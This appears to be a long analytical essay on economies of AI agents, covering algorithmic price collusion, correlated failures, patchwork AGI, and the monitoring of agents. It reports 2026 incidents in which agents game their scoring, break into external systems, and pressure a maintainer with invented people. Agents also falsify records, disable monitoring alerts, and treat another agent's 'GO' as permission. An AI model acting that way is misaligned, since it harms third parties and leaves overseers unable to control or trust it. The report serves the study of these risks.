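Better reasoning is less likely to help when agents gain by being selfish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested agents in public goods games, where contributions benefit everyone but each player would rather leave contributing to the others. Models designed to reason at length contributed less than ordinary language models, and their groups earned less overall. An agent that thinks harder about the checking game may likewise notice that skipping earns more.

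### How pricing agents keep prices high

Firms that sell the same kind of product also face a social dilemma, but their customers benefit when the firms don't cooperate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated this problem, and later researchers reused its simulated market. In one version, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, both charge about $1.47 and each earns $22.30 per round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 for each product and earn $33.75 per round from each.

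Suppose both firms charge $1.92. One can cut its price to $1.66 and earn about $41 in that round, a gain of about $7.40. If its rival responds by cutting its price to $1.47, the first firm's best option is to match it, and it then earns $11.45 less than when both charged $1.92. Even a one-round price war therefore costs the firm more than it gained. If both firms expect such a response, they can keep prices high without making an agreement.

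Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple software would learn this by itself. Their programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the estimate after seeing its profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

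The researchers measured how far the firms had moved from competition towards monopoly:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means full monopoly. In the main experiment with two firms, the average gain was about 85%, equivalent to a firm earning $32 in the example above. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both gradually returned to high prices over the next several rounds. This supports the explanation that the threat of a price war was keeping prices up.

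The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few firms would accept erratic pricing for so long. Language models avoid the problem because they are already trained when a firm starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next decision. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate with the other firm.

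The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should not reduce profits. The other encouraged it to experiment and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to clearly higher ones and to total profits close to the monopoly level. A company could therefore raise its prices through an instruction that looks harmless to its lawyers, and it has little reason to choose the other wording, which earned both firms less.

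To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars. They found only 239 mentions in more than 88,000 sentences, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. When the researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise prices, but the mentions were so rare that it probably explains only part of the agents' behavior.

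The result also held with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents or faced unequal demand. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products avoided competition in another way, by dividing the market between them.

Supporters of agent markets can point out that both experiments with high prices had few sellers, while shopping agents could compare hundreds. Adding sellers did reduce profits in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Shopping agents would also make undercutting a rival more rewarding, because customers would notice the lower price immediately. But the rival's agent would notice it too, and could respond before it had attracted many customers. Easy access to information therefore helps competition most in markets that new sellers can readily enter.

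### Sellers who know more than buyers

Customers can also get a bad deal when prices are low. A driver may not know whether her car needs a major repair, or be able to tell afterwards whether the garage did one. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 agents as four sellers and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem. A major repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a minor repair cost 2 and fixed only a minor problem. A customer whose problem was solved gained 10 minus the price, and one who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

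In theory, competition can stop sellers from recommending the wrong repair if customers can see which repair they received. A seller that charges 7 for a major repair and 3 for a minor one makes a profit of 1 on either, so it has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Customers would look for sellers that profit equally from both repairs, and other sellers would have to copy them. The market as a whole would then earn 24, compared with 12 if customers expect fraud and sellers do only minor repairs.

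The customers' agents chose on price alone and ignored the incentives that prices gave sellers. In markets that lasted a single round, most customers stayed out unless sellers were legally required to fix the problem or told to value the total welfare of both sides. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers came back, but sellers continued to cheat them. Letting customers recognise sellers they had used before had only small and inconsistent effects.

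Erlei and Meub also found that prices were lower than in similar experiments with people, so agents don't always learn to keep them high. Their market had more sellers and far fewer rounds than the one Fish and colleagues used, and either difference could explain the result. In the single-round markets, sellers were almost always honest when instructed to care about fairness or total welfare. But the seller's owner writes those instructions, and honesty would cost the owner money as long as customers couldn't recognise it.

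### Conventions that nobody chose

Large groups of agents also develop habits that none of their owners asked for. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired agents at random, asked both to pick a name from a list, and rewarded them if they picked the same one. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds and could not see the whole group, yet the population settled on a shared name.

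This supports the idea that agents can solve some coordination problems without a central authority. But *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) explains that a group could strongly favour one name even when its members showed no such preference individually.

A small difference in how agents respond to experience could bias a group even if new agents have no bias. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to say A or B. After a mismatch, agents that said B switch 60% of the time, while those that said A switch only 50% of the time. The group will drift towards A. Testing each new agent separately would not reveal this bias, because it appears only after agents interact.

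A preference for one name over another is harmless, but agents could develop similar biases about which delivery terms are normal or which applicants look reliable. A company can test its own agent for bias before releasing it, but no one can run the same test on all the agents it will meet, which may belong to hundreds of different companies.

### Many failures at once

Agents that work well on average can still cause a disaster if they all fail together. This is called correlated failure, and it happens when agents share a model, data or instructions that cause them to go wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If their failures are independent, they will almost never all fail on the same day, but a single shared fault with a 1% chance of appearing each day would stop all of them at once.

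| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on the worst day of a typical year | About 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance that at least two of three chosen agents fail on a given day | 0.03% | 1% |

A hospital could prepare for 20 failures by keeping a few staff on call, but it might have nobody to replace 1,000 agents that fail together. In the bottom row, three independent agents that check each other and decide by majority are about 30 times more reliable than one, but three with the same fault are no more reliable than one. Even if only a tenth of each agent's risk came from the shared fault, all 1,000 would still fail together about once every three years.

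Buying agents from different companies may not remove the shared risk. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that language models from different developers often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. This suggests that the models have a lot in common, perhaps because developers train them on similar data in similar ways, but it doesn't prove that they will make the same mistakes in accounting or medicine.

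Agents can also fail together because they react to each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each seller's price based on the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its competitor's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, enough to turn $100 into more than $20 million in 52 rounds. Baronchelli recounts that the price of a biology book reached $23.7 million. Each rule made some sense on its own, and the sellers were not colluding.

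The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was more serious because people traded at the wrong prices. According to the American regulators' report, a large investor used an automated programme to sell about $4.1 billion of stock market futures, which are contracts whose value follows the market. The programme aimed to account for 9% of recent trading volume, however low the price fell. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other, which increased the trading volume and made the programme sell faster. American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

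The futures exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The exchange was a private company, so supporters of minimal regulation can reasonably say that markets sometimes develop their own safeguards. But the pause worked because so much of the trading took place on one exchange. If agents bargain directly with one another across the internet, there might be no single place where anyone could stop them all.

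### Better rules and binding commitments

Many of these failures depend on the rules agents interact under, which are often easier to change than the agents themselves. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had the same models trade under five sets of market rules, with the same values and costs each time. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central system collected and matched everyone's offers, and 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. Gemini captured all the gains under central matching but only 35.2% in a double auction, so an agent that works well in one market may do badly in another.

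A more ambitious reply is that agents could cooperate better than people because they can make promises they cannot break. In the checking game, each firm could deposit 2 with a third party and lose it by skipping the check. A firm that skipped alone would then earn 2 instead of 4, so each firm would do better by checking. Krier expects agents to make such arrangements cheap, but someone would still have to find out whether each firm had checked.

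If agents could read each other's code, they might not need a deposit. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In the checking game, both firms could submit a program that chooses to check when the other program is identical to it and to skip otherwise. Each firm would then check and earn 3. If one firm switched to a program that always skips, the programs would no longer match, so both firms would skip and earn 2. Neither firm can gain by cheating, even if they meet only once.

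Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space would void the deal. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that has a small chance, say 5%, of checking immediately, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs could keep simulating each other, but the 5% chance ends the chain after 20 steps on average, and both then check. A firm that always skipped against this program would earn 4 in 5% of cases and 2 in the rest, or 2.1 on average, which is less than the 3 it would earn if both checked.

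Real agents are much harder to inspect than these short programs. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that neither people nor other agents can read like ordinary code. A firm could let a competitor test a copy of its agent, but the competitor might learn the highest price the firm would pay. The competitor would also need proof that the firm will use the same model, instructions and memory in the actual deal. Hammond and colleagues note that many results in this area are still theoretical.

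Agents would also have to act sensibly on what they read. In Rehm's experiment, agents voted on a law that would remove one of them from the group. When a preview showed that a named agent would be removed immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when the same law would remove someone only in a later round. Showing the agents the full code lowered support for both versions, but the delayed version still received more support. Most agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had understood what the law would do.

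Two copies of the same model might cooperate without inspecting anything. If an agent believes that its copy will make the same choice, it may conclude that the only possible results are 3 each and 2 each, and so choose to check. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. It is also less convincing if the owners give their copies different instructions. Using the same model everywhere would increase the risk of correlated failure.

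A commitment that nobody can break is dangerous when it is a threat or a mistake. An agent could commit itself to leaking a company's secrets unless the company paid, and have no way to back down if the company refused. Owners can prevent this by keeping the power to override their agents, but other agents then have less reason to trust those agents' commitments.

The same methods could also make collusion easier. Two pricing agents that could read each other's code could commit to matching any price cut at once, and neither would need a costly price war to learn that the other would match. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises companies not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat publication as a way of colluding. A firm that wanted to prove that its agent is honest might therefore have to show the code to an auditor and keep it from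 competitors.

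## Safety when agents act in large numbers

Agents that keep every promise to one another can still make mistakes or go beyond their instructions. Critics expect such failures to become harder to live with as agents multiply, for three reasons:

1. Errors that are rare for one agent become frequent when there are many.
2. Tests of single agents do not reveal what a group of them will do.
3. People cannot supervise agents at the speed at which they work.

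### How rare errors add up

Suppose agents make one serious error per million tasks, such as sending someone's savings to a stranger. A person who gives an agent ten tasks a day could expect to wait about 270 years for one. But if agents do 100 million tasks a day in total, they will make about 100 serious errors every day.

Ordinary testing would probably miss a serious error that occurs once in a million tasks. A developer that tries 10,000 tasks before release has a 1% chance of seeing it. To be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is no higher than one in a million, the developer would need about three million test tasks without one, and the tests would have to resemble what customers ask for.

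Large human workforces also make mistakes, so the errors agents make should be weighed against the human errors they replace. If people made ten serious errors per million tasks and agents made one, handing all 100 million daily tasks to agents would cut serious errors from 1,000 to 100 a day. But cheap agents would also do a lot of work that nobody does now. If people had been doing only 10 million of those tasks, they would have made 100 serious errors a day, so agents would do ten times as much work with the same number of errors. That may be worthwhile overall, but the people harmed by the errors may get none of the benefit.

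Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. A clerk who misreads a rule gets only her own cases wrong, but an agent's misreading can recur in every copy, a problem called correlated failure. Agents also do things that people in the same job rarely would. A clerk who cannot find a figure for a report on medical spending will probably leave it out, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent with a similar assignment broke into an Australian government website.

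### Patchwork AGI

Most methods for making AI safe assume a single powerful system, which its developer can test and correct before release. But Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that patchwork AGI might come first, meaning that a group of agents could do any task people routinely do before any single agent can. Krier, who also made the case for bargaining agents, co-wrote the paper.

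A group of AI agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the report. If groups like this covered enough kinds of work, they could together do whatever a person can, though each agent could still do only a narrow range of tasks.

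Tomašev and colleagues think economics favors groups of specialized agents, since a business won't pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist is good enough. Shared technical standards let the specialists find each other and exchange work. The change could be gradual, as agents add skills, or sudden, if someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks, and it might not require any new model. The group could also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, while the agents set the goals.

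If the hypothesis is right, safety testers have to assess groups of agents. They would correctly find that the coordinating agent can't analyse a company's finances, and in the same way they might clear every member of a group that could carry out a cyberattack together. Nobody could test every possible group, since 1,000 agents can form about 166 million groups of three. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve tasks beyond any one member, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They concede that there may be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives.

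Tomašev and colleagues expect patchwork AGI to take longer to emerge if connecting agents stays expensive. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. This is a problem for people who want agents to make cooperation cheap, including Krier, whose argument for bargaining depends on a very similar fall in costs.

The barter experiment by Rohit and Imas showed that connecting agents does not automatically make them a capable group. A single model may also become generally capable before any group of specialists does. Even then, many copies of that model working together could do things that one copy could not, so safety testing would still need to cover groups.

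Developers rarely test how their agents behave in groups that include other developers' agents. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace and conflict research institute, most safety evaluations take place inside individual companies, and no framework requires companies to examine how their agents behave with a rival's. SIPRI gives the example of two states that use agents for cyberattack and defence. The attacking agent may learn that more aggressive attacks succeed, while the defending agent may learn that striking back works better than blocking. Together they could escalate a conflict in a way that developers would not predict from testing either agent alone.

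### Supervision and the case against full autonomy

A person who needs two minutes to review a task can review 240 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing 100 million tasks a day would take about 417,000 people. About 4,200 people could review a random 1%, but on average they would see only one of the 100 serious errors. Owners could do better by asking people to approve only risky actions, such as large payments. But someone has to know in advance which tasks are risky, and research on medical spending would probably not have looked risky.

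Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argue for a limit on autonomy itself in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give the model. At the lowest level, a program uses the model's output, but that output doesn't affect what the program does next. At successive levels, the model gains control over which of a programmer's paths to follow, then which tools to use, then whether to take another step. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits set in advance.

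With each level of autonomy, people give up some of the control they would use to catch a mistake. A chatbot's false statement does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas an agent may act on its own error. An agent with access to more systems can also leak more data, and an outsider who hijacks it can do more damage. Mitchell and her colleagues accept that some autonomy makes agents more useful, but they found no clear benefit at the highest level that would justify the risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

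The argument is convincing for irreversible actions like launching missiles, where a wrong decision is far worse than a short delay. It is weaker elsewhere, because human approval can add risks. A person would be too slow to approve every move of a system that blocks cyberattacks, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. A ban would also not solve the problem of numbers, since agents one level below full autonomy could still carry out 100 million tasks a day. And a developer cannot simply choose an agent's level of autonomy if the agent can get past its limits, as happened in the largest incident of 2026.

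### The incidents of 2026

Three cases from that summer are especially useful for judging the objection. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing targeted real people and organisations.

| | Hugging Face | AISI test runs | Medicare portal |
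|---|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | About 700 in the attack | Agents in 10 of 122 runs | One |
| Assignment | Hacking exercises | A hacking exercise | Research on medical spending |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | AISI's security team | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Time until whoever ran the agents knew | About a week | Up to three days | Up to eight weeks |
| Harm found | Theft of credentials and limited private data | None | Access to non-public files, but no sign of access to patient records |

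In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

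Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the software that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked, and ran code on dozens of its servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood the scoring, and none of this effort improved their scores.

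Testing these agents one at a time would have missed much of what they could do together. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in.

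Messages from other agents could also overcome an agent's caution. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A test of that agent alone might have ended with the pause and counted as a success.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not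 understand how serious this was. The delay was therefore partly due to poor communication between people, and faster monitoring alone would not have fixed it.

AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

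AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from a small number of events under unusual conditions. It cannot tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of the behavior.

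The Medicare case shows how long a failure can go unnoticed, though it involved only one agent and so is not evidence about groups. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, first failed to get non-public data from another health agency and then broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching "billions" of past runs. It notified the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency did not notice the email until the next day. The government's systems had also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

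More cases came to light in the autumn. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In October it disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of these as critical but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026).

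Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that by late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its models might have affected. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research. If the review had found every affected organisation, dozens among billions of runs would be a very low rate. It would also be a good example of how a failure that is rare in any one run can become common across many runs.

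Outsiders found some of the activity before OpenAI reported it. The research lab Transluce discovered that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). The rudimentary attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems.

### From tests to everyday use

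Most of these agents came from one developer and were still being tested, several with reduced safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence about how often deployed agents with different owners would do the same. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same exercises. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

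If the rate of incidents fell a hundredfold but a hundred times as many agents were running, the number of incidents would stay the same. Customers will also give agents impossible tasks, such as finding a room in a hotel that is full. Impossible or very hard tasks were central to the July attack. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Developers are trying to teach agents to stop and report when a task can't be done, which would help with this cause.

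Agents with different owners might also have less reason to help one another than hundreds of agents built on the same model and stuck on the same problem. But they can come into contact without anyone planning it. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused something that another developer's agent had left in public view. Keeping each company's agents apart inside its own systems is therefore not enough, although these cases fall well short of an alliance between rival companies' agents.

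The July attack is much stronger evidence that a large group of agents can organise itself against its instructions. Investigators had most of the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. No person told the agents to form a group or attack anyone.

The same records partly support the hope that good agents will contain bad ones. Some agents read the message board, concluded that the attack was unethical and left. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But they did not stop the attack, and leaving did nothing to protect Hugging Face. Most of the agents shared one model, so a more varied population might have resisted more, but nobody has tested this on a similar scale.

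### Using agents to watch agents

Supporters can reply that agents can do some of the supervising. Suppose a monitoring agent catches 99% of the 100 serious errors a day and wrongly flags one harmless task in every 1,000. It would raise 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones each day. At two minutes each, about 417 people could check all the alarms, whereas reviewing every task would take 417,000. But only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, so the reviewers might become careless. An owner could instead let the monitor stop every task it flags, which would interrupt just 0.1% of the harmless work.

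OpenAI claims that its current monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI used the incident to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In July, the agents sent an average of about nine messages a minute, and at that rate they could send about 270 more in that time. OpenAI's long-term goal is to shut down severe cases automatically.

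Whether this works depends partly on the offence-defence balance and partly on whether the monitors are reliable. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique.

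Agents may also interfere with the systems that monitor them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had weakened a monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. An owner could reduce this risk by running the monitor on separate computers with a different model, preferably one from another developer. That would cost more and require sharing sensitive records with an outside system.

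Monitoring also works only if it is switched on. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. With minimal regulation, each owner would decide how closely to monitor its own agents, and most would have far less money and expertise than OpenAI.

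## Whether many agents means many centres of power

Few owners could afford to build their own monitoring, so most would probably buy it from the company that supplies their agents. They would depend on that company, and on a few others, for much else. Control over agents can become concentrated at four layers:

- Computing hardware: whoever owns the chips and data centres can raise the rent or cut off a customer.
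- Models: a developer can change how every agent that uses its model behaves, or withdraw the model.
- Platforms: whoever runs the marketplaces and payment systems where agents meet sets the rules, ranks the sellers and takes a fee.
- Owners: the people and organisations that instruct the agents keep what they earn.

An agent needs hardware, a model and usually a platform, regardless of who owns the agent. A company that dominates one of these layers can therefore have power over millions of agents, even if control of the other layers is widely spread.

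### Counting independent suppliers

Suppose a million agents run on four models, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring the shares and adding them, which gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the effective number of suppliers, about 3.3, which means the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 suppliers of equal size. It would be just as concentrated with a billion agents and the same shares.

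The table extends the example to the other layers, again with invented shares.

| Layer | Who controls it | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Two cloud companies, 60% and 40% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Models | Four developers, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Platforms | Two marketplaces, 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Owners | One company with 500,000 agents, and 500,000 people with one each | 0.25 | 4.0 |

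The agents have 500,001 owners, but ownership is as concentrated as if four owners had equal shares, because one company has half the agents.

These numbers measure size, but power also depends on how easily customers can leave. A developer with 10% of the market may therefore have a stronger hold over its customers than one with 40%. The numbers also leave out links between layers. If all four developers rented from the same data centre, its owner could stop all one million agents.

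Control of AI models has become less concentrated since 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that among companies selling the use of language models, the concentration index used by American antitrust authorities (the sum of squared market shares, times 10,000) fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. That is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized suppliers to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The top four companies still had 81% of the market, which counts as highly concentrated under the authorities' 2023 guidelines because its index is above 1,800, although the paper calls it "moderately concentrated".

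Ownership of hardware, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even if the five had equal shares, the effective number of owners would be at most about ten. That is still more than for models, but the two layers overlap. Google, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest owner, also develops its own models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. A model developer may therefore depend on a direct competitor for its chips.

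The leading developers use only part of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Smaller companies can therefore still find chips to rent. But Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

### Platforms that agents could bypass or strengthen

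Booking sites and online marketplaces earn fees partly because dealing with each other directly is a lot of work for buyers and sellers. If a traveller's agent could ask every hotel in a city about late check-in and negotiate a price, hotels would have less reason to pay a booking site. Agents could also make it easier to change suppliers. Someone who dislikes her tax adviser may stay because she dreads explaining her finances to a new one, but her agent could explain them in seconds.

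However, besides introducing buyers to sellers, platforms also check sellers, settle disputes and sell insurance, and customers would still want someone to do this. Platforms might therefore survive, but they might earn less because an agent could compare several of them for each purchase.

Agents could also make platforms stronger. A company with hundreds of millions of users could give them free agents that deal only with businesses on its system. In March 2025 Meta launched free agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram, which customers could reach only through Meta's services. A closed system can keep out fraudulent agents, much as an app store keeps out some harmful software. Its owner can also charge businesses for access to customers who no longer see offers from elsewhere. Closed systems have a head start because one company can set one up by itself, whereas an open network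 needs competing companies to agree on technical standards and on how agents will find and trust each other.

Control over who gets work can create inequality even among identical agents. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents in each of 12 simulated worlds, where they had to solve cybersecurity tasks to earn the energy that kept them running. The agents in every world held elections. In six worlds the winner assigned the tasks, while in the other six the winner had no power and software assigned them at random. Inequality in tasks and energy averaged 0.085 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the winner assigned the tasks, and winners gave themselves more of the work.

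But the worlds with a powerful leader also ran more smoothly. Out of 25 days, they had about 2.7 fewer on which nobody received work, and the longest time an agent went without work was shorter. A platform could similarly improve a market while taking more of the gains for itself. Unlike the agents, which could not move to a world with a better leader, a platform's customers can sometimes leave.

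### Why firms might grow

On Coase's account of why firms exist, agents would make firms larger if they cut the cost of managing work internally by more than the cost of buying it on the market. Suppose a firm uses a contractor for a job because arranging the contract costs $80 and coordinating the work internally would cost $100. If agents cut these costs to $20 and $10, the firm will do the job itself, even though arranging the contract now costs a quarter as much. Agents could therefore make contracting cheaper and still leave fewer independent businesses.

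*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives several reasons why the internal cost might fall further. Human managers can absorb only so much information, and staff may shirk when nobody is watching, whereas agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. A firm with many agents also collects more data about how they do their work. It can use the data to improve one agent and copy the improvement to the others, which gives it an advantage over smaller firms.

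Firms might also spread into new industries if agents can apply what they learn in one business to another. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms merge or split depending on how much it costs to keep different skills within one firm. As this cost falls in the model, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in almost every industry.

This argument assumes that a company can rely on its own agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to one company and still coordinated against its instructions, so large firms may have to spend more on supervision than Hadfield and Koh suggest. Hadfield and Koh also point out that large firms don't necessarily have market power. If ten giant companies each competed in every industry, customers might have more choice than if each industry had two specialist firms. But those ten companies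 would still make most of the economy's decisions, which matters to anyone who values dispersed power for political reasons.

Competition can also weaken among firms that stay separate. Hadfield and Koh suggest that one supplier might sell competing shops pricing agents that are good at jointly keeping prices high. The shops would have different owners but would in effect set prices together.

### Whose interests an agent serves

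Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book a flight to Lisbon that arrives before noon. Two flights suit her equally well. One costs $250, and the other costs $500, but its airline pays a $40 commission to the company that runs the agent. An agent loyal to the traveller books the cheaper flight, while one loyal to the company books the more expensive one. In the second case, she pays an extra $250 so that the company can earn $40, and she may never find out that the cheaper flight existed.

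Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, call an agent loyal to its user an "agent advocate" and one loyal to a platform company a "platform agent". An advocate represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client, while a platform agent deals with both sides and arranges the match to suit the company. If everyone used platform agents, a few companies could decide what billions of agents favour.

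Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm unless people intervene. Platform companies already have users and data about how those users work, and they need to earn back the billions they have spent on AI. Most people ignore targeted advertisements today, but a platform agent that had read someone's messages for years could tailor its persuasion to her. She might find it easy to change her bank, tax adviser or favourite shop, but replacing the agent that arranged these services would be hard because a new one would have to learn everything about her again.

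Some models already steer purchases when their operators ask them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (Wu et al., 2026) tested 23 leading models with instructions that gently favoured a sponsored flight, and most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much. Companies have a growing reason to give such instructions. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year, though this revenue does not show that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers.

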